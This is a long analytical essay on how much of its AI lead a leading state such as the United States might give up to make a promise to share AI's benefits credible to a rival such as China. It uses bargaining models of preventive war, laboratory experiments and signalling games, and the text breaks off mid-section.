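# How much AI lead a leading state should sacrifice to make sharing credible

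## The choice facing an AI leader that promises to share

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and China is its closest competitor. Several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. A country that had such systems well before the others might use them to design new weapons, cripple foreign computer networks or meddle in politics abroad. Some writers think the first country to build them could even gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority so great that the country could impose its will on all others and keep that position.

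Other states would want to prevent this, and some ways of preventing it are violent. The leading state can try to reassure them with a *sharing promise*, a commitment that once it has the upper hand, it will share AI's benefits with others and not dominate them. But the other states know in advance that a state that has already won can break such a promise with few consequences. One remedy is for the leading state to give up part of its advantage beforehand to make its promise more credible. Doing so exposes it to some dangers and protects it from others, so it must decide how much to give up.

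The *leader* is the state that is ahead and promises to share. The *rival* is the state behind it, which must decide whether to accept. In most of the literature these are the United States and China. Companies build the systems, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, gives reasons to speak of states. The American government already buys AI for military use and may draw closer to the companies. Rivals may also assume close ties whether or not they exist. When DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built a program that beat the best human players of Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

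### The plan to win first and share afterwards

The plan has had prominent supporters since 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be as decisive as the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 of its own people. He therefore wants the democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years. The United States would make China an offer only once "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". It would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept common safety rules and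 limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner models this on nuclear policy, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology in exchange for their joining a non-proliferation regime backed by American military power.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar plan that he called an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if temporary, by scaling up quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to secure military superiority (the stick) and offer the benefits to a widening circle of countries (the carrot), until even its worst adversaries did better by giving up the competition. Amodei compared the carrot to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 address to the United Nations on the peaceful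 uses of nuclear energy. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) starts from the same speech and proposes that the United States and its allies lead in AI and use that position for the general good.

Proposals differ in what they would give the rival. Aschenbrenner offers non-interference. In June 2026 Amodei described a coalition that shares chips and chip-making equipment among its members and denies them to everyone outside. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but would have to reject AI-powered repression to join. In his 2024 essay, he had also hoped that AI would give dissidents tools that dictators could not block. The Chinese leadership could easily read all this as a plan to remove it from power, in which case even a credible promise would be of little use to it.

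Sharing benefits is also different from sharing power. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* defines benefit sharing as efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits. New medicines and cheaper energy fit that definition and would be welcome almost anywhere, but they would do little to protect a country from a neighbour that had decided to overrule it.

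### Why the promise is weakest when it matters most

States mostly keep promises because they are penalized for breaking them. Other governments retaliate, trade suffers, the next treaty is harder to get, and sometimes voters object. Patell and Guest examine what happens to these penalties once a state holds a decisive strategic advantage. Governments punish one another through repeated dealings, which such a state would no longer need. It is also unclear that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. The state would still have some reason to keep its promise, because ruling the world as a tyrant has drawbacks and a country with powerful AI could prosper without doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that this reason alone could make the promise credible, and it is hard to see why a rival would stake its survival on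 it.

The result is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Even a sincere promise can fail, because the officials who make it may leave office, or may stay and change their minds once they hold power that nobody has held before. The rival fears *domination*, the leader's use of a decisive strategic advantage to override the rival's sovereignty. The promise has to hold when the leader is most able to dominate and least exposed to punishment.

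Aschenbrenner's timing makes this worse. By the time it is clear that the United States will win, the rival has little left to bargain with except the threat to sabotage the US project, and it is running out of time to do that. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to disable an opponent's computing clusters before anyone has a permanent lead. In the same chapter, he dismisses arms control treaties on AI as unstable, because breaking out of one would be too tempting when a few months could decide everything. But if no state can be trusted to keep a treaty when dominance is within reach, the rival has no reason to trust a dominant state's promise to share.

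A rival in this position can launch a *preventive attack*, using force, sabotage or cyberattack now to stop another state from becoming stronger later. It can race, cutting corners on safety to catch up. Or it can choose *acquiescence*, letting the leader proceed without attacking, sabotaging or racing recklessly. Even though the rival is weaker, it may prefer a bad war now to being helpless later if it expects a large enough *power shift*, meaning a change between now and later in what each side could gain by fighting.

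All this assumes the hardest case, in which the rival is sure that the leader will win and that winning means dominance. Real governments would be much less certain. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, the leader would have to, among other things, reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level, and it is far from clear that AI could do that. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it for conquest. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the reassurance only has to last until then. Each of these doubts reduces the reassurance needed. The leader can keep the rival's fear below the point at which an attack seems worthwhile without proving that it has no hostile intent.

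### What a leader can give up

The *lead* is the leader's advantage in AI, measured in months of capability or as a ratio of computing power. A *sacrifice* is any part of that lead given up in advance. The announced size of a sacrifice can differ greatly from its real size. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks while its research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and a rival's analysts could make the same calculation.

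Sacrifices take four main forms, and the last of them limits how the leader may use its lead while leaving the lead itself intact.

- The leader can develop AI more slowly, by delaying training runs, restricting research or stopping for a time. The most ambitious version is the agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Slowing down alone costs the leader time, because a rival that keeps going closes the gap, and it also postpones whatever good the better systems would have done.
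- It can transfer technology or computing power to the rival: chips, models or the methods for building them. The cost is that the rival may turn them to military use, and know-how, once given, cannot be taken back.
- It can place assets where others can reach them. Patell and Guest suggest housing a large number of American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. The United States would go on using them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its word. The leader pays with security, since the host might also take the chips when the leader had done nothing wrong.
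- It can accept limits on use. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, for example, or developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Such limits cost little computing power, but they take away speed and secrecy that the leader might badly want in a real emergency.

Limits on use are probably the easiest of the four to adopt and to get around. Patell and Guest note that a 2014 war powers bill covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An attack that AI systems carry out in an afternoon could fall outside the bill because it meets neither condition.

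### Three things a sacrifice might do

People who favour concessions often have different purposes in mind, and a concession that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

A sacrifice might show good intentions, but only if a leader bent on domination would refuse to give up part of the means to it. If the sacrifice is a *sunk cost*, which the leader bears whatever it does later, there is reason to think an aggressive leader would make it gladly and wait.

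A sacrifice might instead reduce the leader's later ability to dominate, or at least what it would gain by trying. The leader's character then matters much less. A smaller lead may never become a decisive advantage. Chips held abroad impose a *contingent cost*, which the leader bears only if it breaks its promise.

A sacrifice might instead give the rival something valuable now that it can keep. The rival would then be better off even if the promise later proved worthless, and it would have more to lose by starting a war. This approach also creates a risk of *exploitation*, in which the rival takes the concession without showing the restraint it was meant to secure.

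A hypothetical example shows how much these purposes can differ. Suppose the leader has ten units of computing power and the rival has two, a ratio of five to one. If the leader destroys two of its units, it shows that it will accept a loss, and the ratio falls only to four to one. If it gives those two units to the rival instead, the ratio falls to two to one, because the rival gains what the leader loses. If it moves them to a third country and keeps using them, the ratio stays at five to one unless the leader breaks its word and the host destroys them, in which case it falls to four to one. Each option involves two units but leaves the rival in a quite different position, so a figure for how much lead to give up means little unless one also knows the form and purpose of the sacrifice.

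### The costs and gains to compare

Each further piece of its lead that the leader gives up leaves it with less protection if the rival turns out to be the one planning to dominate, and with less time for safety. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the United States can "cash in" some of it, for instance by pausing for six months during the fastest progress to make sure the systems are under control. A leader that has already used those months to reassure its rival may not have them when it needs them. The two uses can overlap, though, because a pause for safety also narrows the gap, and the rival can see that happening.

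The main benefit of giving up some lead is a lower risk of preventive attack, weighted by how terrible the attack and the war after it would be. Even if an attack was never likely, the leader also benefits from a rival that acquiesces, because that rival would commit less sabotage and be under less pressure to build dangerous systems in a hurry. The leader should keep giving up lead as long as the safety gained from each further reduction outweighs what it loses. If the risk of attack is small to begin with, the right amount to give up may be close to zero.

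The benefits of giving up lead may not rise steadily. A badly frightened rival may be no calmer after a small concession, so giving up the first month of lead may achieve nothing and giving up the sixth a great deal. A leader that gives up its whole lead has switched to a policy of maintaining a balance of power, and has no victory left to make promises about. The sacrifice needed may also change over time. Patell and Guest warn that a deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made many times richer, so an amount that would restrain the leader now might not restrain it later.

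Patell and Guest argue that a leader that makes concessions to an adversary would be acting for its own benefit, though some readers will see any concession as weakness. They reason that a war with a near-equal would be extremely destructive even for the winner. They point to the Cold War, when the United States at times arranged its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

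People who agree that AI should slow down disagree about whether to sacrifice some of the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and supported coordinating with China on safety while continuing export controls on chips. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

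## How large a shift in power a rival will accept without attacking

A rival that sees the leader pulling ahead must weigh war now against the peace it can expect later. Political scientists who treat war as a failure of bargaining have modeled when a rival would prefer war. Their models can be used to estimate roughly how much of a coming power shift the leader would have to cancel to avoid an attack.

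### Why a rival might fight while it still can

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Governments may miss it because they hide or exaggerate their strength, which leads each to misjudge what the other would accept. But even when each knows exactly what the other would accept, a commitment problem can prevent a settlement. Fearon explains preventive war this way.

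In Fearon's model, one state proposes terms in each period and the other accepts them or fights. The proposing state will soon be stronger, and both know it. Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the other will bear without fighting, whatever it promised before. Until then, it can offer at most everything at stake in the current period. If the shift in power is large enough, even that is too little, and the other state attacks.

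In this model, the leader in AI is the rising state, even though it is already ahead. The rival is the declining state even if its own AI is improving fast, because decline here refers only to the rival's chances in a war against the leader.

A rival may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the leader is stronger. This can happen even if the rival doesn't expect to be attacked later and neither side misjudges the other or wants a war. Fearon gives the example of Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that relied on oil. The rival has this reason to attack even when it has no doubts about the leader's intentions, though such doubts can make matters worse.

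Fearon also discusses 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans without ever attacking Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a weaker Austria would have had to accept more of this pressure. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, but it made them more willing to risk war.

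The rival also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands. If it could, the leader would gain nothing from its new strength, and the rival would have no need to attack early. A rival with nuclear forces that AI could not disarm would come closer to being able to make that commitment than one whose forces were about to become useless.

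Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large and rapid shifts in power can lead to preventive wars, attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first, and wars over things that themselves bring military power, such as the Golan Heights. Powell also uses Britain in the 1930s to argue that better information does not always prevent war. As British leaders learned more about Hitler's aims, they became surer that they would rather fight than satisfy him. Likewise, a leading state that is perfectly open about its AI plans may only confirm that its rival has good reason to fight.

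Powell describes another cause of war, which has little to do with the size of the shift. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may prefer to fight if maintaining its forces indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A rival that could stay safe only by matching the leader's spending on computing for decades might attack even if the balance of power never moved. Limiting the shift therefore removes one cause of war but not this one.

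### The limit in a model with two periods

This section simplifies Fearon's model from infinitely many periods to two, today and the whole of the future. The stakes, meaning everything the two states are contending over, are worth 1 today and W in the future. The rival's chance of winning a war is p1 today and p2 in the future, and if it fights, it loses c for each unit of the stakes. Winning could mean conquest, or only destroying enough data centres to stop the leader's programme.

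If the rival fights today, it fights over both periods at once. War is then worth

(1 + W)(p1 − c).

If it keeps the peace, the leader can give it at most all of today's stakes, which are worth 1. Later the leader will offer no more than the rival could expect from fighting at that point, which is p2 − c for each unit. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + W(p2 − c).

The rival attacks when war is worth more than peace. After the terms that appear on both sides cancel, the condition is

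W(p1 − p2) > 1 − p1 + c.

The left side is the rival's future loss from its decline in strength. The right side is the most that can deter it from attacking, which is the part of today's stakes it could not expect to win by fighting plus the cost of war. This is Fearon's condition in different notation. Dividing both sides by W gives the largest fall the rival will tolerate in its chance of winning, (1 − p1 + c)/W.

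Suppose that W is 4, p1 is 0.5 and c is 0.2. War today is worth 5 × 0.3, or 1.5, to the rival. The rival will accept a fall in its chance of winning of at most 0.7/4, or 0.175, from 0.5 to 0.325. If the leader's current plans would lower that chance by 0.40, to 0.10, the leader has to reduce the planned shift by 0.225, which is more than half of it.

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The 0.225 is a change in the rival's chance of winning a war, and nobody knows how to convert that exactly into months of lead or numbers of chips. The formula is more useful for showing what the answer depends on. If the future matters more, so that W is 9, the rival tolerates a fall of only about 0.08 and the leader has to give up about 0.32. If the rival would lose less by fighting, with c at 0.1, the leader has to give up 0.25. The rival might also lose little by sabotage that is hard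 to trace.

The formula must be corrected because the rival's share of the future cannot fall below zero. With c at 0.3, war today is worth 1 to the rival. The leader can match that by handing over all of today's stakes, and the rival will then accept any fall in its power. Much the same is true of a rival that is already weak. If its chance of winning today is only 0.3 and c is 0.2, it attacks only if the future matters more than nine times as much as the present. The most dangerous rival in this model still has a fair chance of winning but is about to lose it. However, if the rival's rulers think domination would be worse than losing everything at stake, they may attack in some cases where they otherwise would not.

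A sacrifice also works better if it holds the leader back later, or strengthens the rival only by the time the leader would have pulled ahead. Chips that strengthen the rival today may raise its chance of winning today as much as its chance later. The fall in its chance of winning would then stay the same size, while fighting now would become more attractive. In the example, raising p1 from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the fall the rival will tolerate from 0.175 to 0.15.

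### Paying today in place of giving up more

When the shift is within the limit, the leader has to hand over only part of today's stakes, equal to p1 − c + W(p1 − p2). In the example, this is 0.3 plus four times the fall from p1 to p2. The table gives the amounts, with the rival's future share never below zero.

| Fall in the rival's chance of winning | Its chance later | Value to it of peace later | What the leader must hand over today |
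|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.5 (more than there is) |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.5 (more than there is) |
| 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Reducing the fall from 0.40 to 0.30 would not stop the rival from attacking now, because it would still be too weak to win anything by fighting later. A leader that concluded from this result that concessions do not work would have stopped too early.

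Below the limit, payment and sacrifice are interchangeable. For each additional 0.01 of the shift that the leader keeps, it must pay the rival another 0.04 today. However the leader combines the two, the rival ends up with 1.5 in total and the leader keeps the remaining 3.5. If war does as much damage to the leader as to the rival, fighting would leave the leader with 1.5, so it gains 2 by avoiding war.

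Nothing in the model favors one mixture over another, but a real leader has reasons to keep its lead, which also protects it against other states and gives it time for safety work. It would therefore want to give up just enough lead to get within the limit and provide the rest of the compensation in forms that do not make the rival stronger, such as medicines, access to markets or the settlement of an old dispute. The rival has to receive this compensation before the power shift, because a promise to provide it afterwards would lack credibility for the same reason as the promise to share.

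### When states can bargain over power itself

In Fearon's main model, neither state controls how power shifts. Fearon adds that a rising state may have a reason to limit its new strength or transfer some of it away, because doing so may save it from attack. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) develops this idea into a proof, again using a model with two periods. The two states can divide both the disputed territory and the resources that determine who would win a war in the next period. When they can divide these resources freely, war never happens, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up enough of its future strength to make its later restraint believable, which is 0.225 in the example above.

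On this account, a power shift leads to war only if something makes bargaining over power impossible or not worthwhile. Chadefaux gives several historical cases of such bargaining. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the rebuilt French navy at two-thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War, the United States was on course to overtake the British navy, and it called the conference that produced the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty limited five navies and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, put French and German coal and steel under a common authority that could monitor production and fine violators. Germany could keep growing, but it would have had trouble using that growth for a secret military build-up.

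The cases show that states sometimes bargain over power. They are weaker evidence that the bargaining prevented wars, because nobody knows whether Britain and the United States would have fought without the naval treaty. Chadefaux adds that many dangerous shifts never occur because states foresee the reaction and hold back. If so, there have been more such bargains than we can observe. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a shift that never happened leaves little evidence.

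Chadefaux also sets out the conditions under which bargaining over power can fail, and several of them apply to AI.

Some kinds of power, such as morale, training and knowledge, are hard to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because they win wars only in combination with material resources, which a state can adjust. In AI, a leading state can limit the computing power its researchers use, even though it can't make them forget what they know.

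Power may also shift in large steps. A state's first nuclear weapon changes its position all at once, and a rising state may then have to choose between a concession too small to prevent an attack and one so large that the rising state itself becomes endangered. If the decisive step in AI were a single system that one country has and the other lacks, the leader would face the same choice, with no intermediate sacrifice available.

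What makes a state powerful may also be valuable in itself. Chadefaux notes that China, for example, might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. The problem is unusually severe for AI, since the same chips can be used to design medicines and weapons. Chadefaux proves that in such cases war can occur when the two states value the future differently. The declining state wants large concessions now to make up for what it is about to lose, and an impatient rising state will refuse. Chadefaux suspects that autocracies are more patient than democracies, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. The United States and China would be such a pair, though Chadefaux warns that patience is hard to measure.

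Other countries also complicate the bargain. A state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbour is also weaker against the others, and this loss grows with the number of states it has to deal with. In a simple three-state model, Chadefaux finds that this can make war the better choice even when everyone is fully informed. An American sacrifice meant to reassure China would also reduce the American lead over Russia.

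Domestic politics can block a deal too. In 1930, someone tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a further naval agreement that many on the right and in the army saw as treason. A new leader may also reverse an earlier leader's concessions, and a rival that expects this will discount the sacrifice from the start.

### Hidden build-ups and slow ones

An AI lead depends largely on what governments and companies choose to do, such as how many chips they buy and which systems they train. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from deliberate military investment, and that this changes the conditions under which preventive war occurs. If the rival can see every investment, there is no war, because the leader knows which build-up would provoke an attack and avoids it. War becomes possible when investments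 can stay hidden, because a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only once it is complete. Its adversaries know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building anything.

A rival that suspects a hidden programme could therefore still attack a leader that has really given up part of its lead. Suppose the leader in the example gives up the required 0.225, but the rival sees one chance in five that it is secretly carrying on with the full plan, which would make the future worth nothing to the rival. That doubt lowers the value of peace to the rival from 1.5 to 1.4, so it attacks. To prevent this, the leader could give up about 0.256 instead, or it could let the rival inspect enough to remove the doubt, which might be a smaller sacrifice. The leader should expect little credit for sacrifices that depend on restraint in research, because a company can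 hide a better training method far more easily than a large data centre.

Uncertainty can also favour peace. The models above mostly assume that states know how far power will shift, but in practice states have to estimate this from past and present capabilities. *Peaceful Uncertainty* adds this estimation to a model of war and finds that commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than models without it predict. The two findings about uncertainty are compatible because they concern different doubts. A rival may wait and see if it is unsure whether AI will bring a decisive advantage, but it has less reason to wait if it is sure of that and unsure only whether the leader is building the AI in secret.

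Slowing the shift, often the first concession people suggest, can prevent an attack in the model if it gives the leader more to hand over. Suppose the rival's chance of winning fell by a total of 0.40 in three equal steps, and the leader had a full period's stakes to hand over between steps. The leader could then compensate the rival each time, and the rival would not attack. But three steps in quick succession would be no better than one large fall, because the leader would have no more to hand over than before.

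If the leading state's original plan would provoke an attack, pausing before resuming it only delays the attack. The rival has no reason to attack during the pause, but when the pause is about to end, it faces the same choice as at the start and attacks then. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2017) studies a model in which shifts play out over any number of periods, and finds that war can occur under a broader set of conditions than earlier work had shown. Even relatively slow shifts can cause war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay.

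Slowing down may therefore not be enough if the leader sets no limit on its final advantage, because the rival cares about how far the leader will eventually get ahead as well as how soon. Halving the pace without such a limit may postpone an attack, but the delay is useful only if the leader uses the extra time. A limit that the rival can check, such as a maximum ratio of the leader's computing power to its own, directly restricts how much relative power the rival will lose.

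### Preventive war in the laboratory

Wars between great powers are too rare and too varied to test these predictions well. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested them by having 470 students at Nanjing Audit University play a bargaining game for money.

Each round had up to two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens and ended the round, and the winner got all 20. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second. Fighting in the first stage was worth 11 tokens on average (20 × 0.8 − 5). The rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, because a declining player who fought then would also forfeit what it had already accepted. In theory, every declining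 player should have fought in the first stage.

The students played 20 rounds, with new partners each time except in one version. Abbink and colleagues changed one feature of the basic game in each of the other six versions.

| Change from the basic game | Prediction | Declining players who fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance is 70% instead of 80% | Peace | 41.0% |
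| Second-stage offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner and same roles throughout | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

A smaller power shift, a binding offer and a more expensive war all reduced fighting, which is the direction the theory predicts. In the basic game, the rising players' average offer fell from 8.3 tokens while they were weak to about half a token once they were strong, as the rival in the theory fears. Rising players could also announce a non-binding plan for the second stage in advance, which is perhaps the closest laboratory equivalent to a promise to share after winning. These announcements had no detectable effect on whether the other player fought.

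The experiment did not show the sharp limit that the theory predicted. Where the theory predicted certain war, more than two in five declining players chose not to fight. In the version with the smaller shift, an offer of 9 tokens should have been enough to prevent every war, yet a quarter of the players who were offered all 10 fought. Fairness probably explains some of this. When fighting cost 9 tokens, any first-stage offer above 7 should have satisfied the declining player, but many insisted on 10. The rising players learned to offer 10, and there were almost no wars in the later rounds.

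This suggests that a leader should give up more than the calculated minimum. In the worked example, a perfectly calculating rival becomes indifferent between war and peace at a sacrifice of 0.225, and the students' behaviour gives no reason to think that the danger ends there. Talking to the rival may also help. Messages reduced fighting more than binding offers did, even though players could break any promise they made in them. Rising players who could make binding offers also tended to offer more than they needed to, and they earned no more than in the basic game.

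The experiment has limits. The students earned about ten dollars each on average, and Abbink and colleagues point out that losing a few yuan is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives. The rising player could not start a war or give up any of its future strength. The experimenters made the shift smaller by weakening the declining player in the first stage, whereas a leader's sacrifice would leave the rival stronger in the second. Abbink and colleagues suggest a later experiment in which a player's current gains change its future strength, which would be closer to the leader's choice.

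## Whether giving up lead proves good intentions

In Fearon's model of preventive war, the leader's character makes no difference, because any state that grows stronger will demand more. But only some leaders would want to dominate, and the rival cannot see which kind it faces. Giving up part of the lead could prove good intentions, provided that only a well-meaning leader would do it. Patell and Guest examined this possibility with a simple game, and their results are mostly discouraging.

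### A leader whose aims the rival cannot see

In Patell and Guest's game, the leader tries to prove that it will hold back. They adapted it from one of Fearon's in which a state tries to prove that it is willing to fight. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival doesn't. The leader moves first, making a sacrifice of size m as a signal. The rival sees the sacrifice and either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and then either dominates or refrains.

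Peace without domination is worth zero to both sides. Each side loses c in a preventive war. The rival loses V_B if it is dominated, and V_B is larger than c, so a rival that was sure it would be dominated would fight first. An aggressive leader gains V_D by dominating the rival, while a restrained leader gains nothing from it.

Giving up lead proves good intentions only if a restrained leader would do it and an aggressive one would refuse. The rival must wait if it sees the sacrifice and attack if it does not, and neither the rival nor either type of leader can have a reason to act differently. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium.

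### Why an aggressive leader would pay a sunk cost too

Suppose such an arrangement existed, with a sunk cost m as the signal. An aggressive leader that didn't send the signal would lose c in the war that followed. If it did send the signal, the rival would wait, and the leader would then dominate, ending up with V_D − m. Copying the signal is therefore better for the aggressive leader as long as V_D − m > −c, or m < V_D + c.

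A leader seeking domination would not copy a signal whose size, m, exceeds V_D + c. But a restrained leader would not send it either, because it gains nothing from domination to offset the loss. It would lose m by sending the signal and only c by fighting, and m is larger than c. Both types prefer war, so no sunk cost can distinguish them.

The restrained leader drops out much sooner, once m exceeds c. Suppose war reduces the leader's payoff by 10 and domination is worth 60 to an aggressive leader.

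| Sunk cost | Restrained leader's result if it pays | Aggressive leader's result if it pays | Who prefers paying to a war that costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −8 | 52 | Both |
| 30 | −30 | 30 | Only the aggressive leader |
| 80 | −80 | −20 | Neither |

When the sacrifice required is 30, only an aggressive leader is willing to make it. Both types of leader want to avoid war, but the aggressive type also wants to protect its chance to dominate, so it will sacrifice more. A rival that judged goodwill by the size of a sunk sacrifice could therefore mistake the aggressive type for the well-intentioned one.

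Losses that continue in later years whatever the leader does don't prove good intentions either, for the same reason. Patell and Guest accept that sunk costs can help in one indirect way, because voters who have watched their government sacrifice resources to support a promise may be angrier if it breaks that promise.

### A penalty large enough to stop an aggressive leader

A contingent cost is a penalty, m, that the leader incurs only if it dominates. An aggressive leader then gets V_D − m from domination and zero from restraint, so it holds back only if m is at least V_D. In the example, m must be at least 60, because at 59 the leader would still gain 1 by dominating. If the penalty is large enough, both types of leader accept it and the rival waits, even though the rival has learned nothing about which type it faces.

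A contingent cost reveals the leader's type in only one case. An aggressive leader might prefer fighting now to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up and threaten it. If the penalty is at least V_D + c, such a leader will refuse the arrangement and so reveal its type. Even this leader would pay a sunk cost, just as a well-intentioned one would.

The penalty is hard to design because it has to match what an aggressive leader would gain by dominating. Patell and Guest mainly propose escrow, in which a third party holds assets that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise. They give no figure for the deposit, and an amount large enough to deter an aggressive leader may be politically unacceptable in the United States. Economic growth could also make the deposit trivial, so they suggest adding to it over time or depositing things that AI cannot make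 more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

If the third party returns the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then. Patell and Guest suggest setting the date well after the leader reaches some agreed level of AI, which would at least give the rival time to negotiate or catch up. The leader might also take the assets back by force, but it would have to strike the third party and the rival at the same time, before the third party could destroy the assets.

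If the leader needs computer chips to dominate, losing them makes the attempt more likely to fail. This gives chips an advantage over money as a deposit, because they could work even if they were worth much less than V_D.

### When the leader's aims may change

So far the leader's type has been fixed, but governments and their aims change. Patell and Guest add a chance p that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the rival waits, it expects to lose p × V_B, and if it attacks, it loses c. It therefore waits only if

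p ≤ c/V_B.

If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, the limit is a 10% chance of domination. Even a rival certain of the present government's good intentions would attack if it saw a 20% chance that a later government would dominate it. No signal from the present government can remove that doubt entirely. Patell and Guest think continuous diplomacy would help a little, because each contact would give the rival new evidence about whether American aims are changing.

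In this version of the game, the decisive advantage is certain. Patell and Guest do not extend the formula to a rival that doubts this, but the extension is short. The rival's expected loss from waiting becomes the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage, times the chance that it misuses the advantage, times V_B. The rival waits only if

chance of advantage × chance of misuse ≤ c/V_B.

Suppose the rival puts the chance of advantage at 60% and the chance of misuse at 50%. The product is 30%, three times the 10% limit. If the leader gives up enough lead to cut the chance of advantage to 20%, the product falls to 10% and the rival waits. To get the same result while keeping its lead, the leader would have to persuade the rival that the chance of misuse is only about 17%.

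The formula treats the two routes equally, but lowering the rival's estimate of misuse is much harder than lowering the chance of a decisive advantage. An aggressive leader would also send the signals that might lower that estimate, and the rival can learn little from them about future governments. Giving up lead therefore reassures the rival mainly by making a decisive advantage less likely. If the chance of one stays at 60%, the rival is no safer, however much lead the leader has given up.

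The 10% limit depends heavily on numbers that only the rival's rulers know. If they think domination would be a hundred times as bad as war, the limit falls to 1%, and the leader in the example would have to cut the chance of advantage to 2%. The game also assumes that a preventive attack always works. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the leader, and a failed attack did not change the leader's aims, the limit would double to 20%, and cutting the chance of advantage to 40% would be enough.

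A leader could try to remove its own ability to dominate while keeping its full lead. Patell and Guest discuss *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that would make domination impossible even for a state with the best AI. The leader might build systems that cannot design new weapons, or that refuse to even when their operators ask. To be reassured, the rival would have to believe that every system it knew about had these limits and that there were no other systems. It would also have to trust that the systems would not help build successors without the same limits. Ordinary scientific discoveries made with AI could be turned into weapons too. A ratio of computing power is a cruder safeguard, but the rival can check it more easily.

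### Why Kydd reaches a more hopeful answer

In the best-known theory of reassurance between states, a state can show that its intentions are good. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain a two-round version of the theory and test it with students playing for money.

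In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. A benign player earns $1 if both cooperate and $0.67 if only its partner does. A hostile player earns $0.67 if both cooperate and $1 if only its partner does. Either type earns $0.33 if neither player cooperates and nothing if it cooperates alone. Players know their own type but not their partner's.

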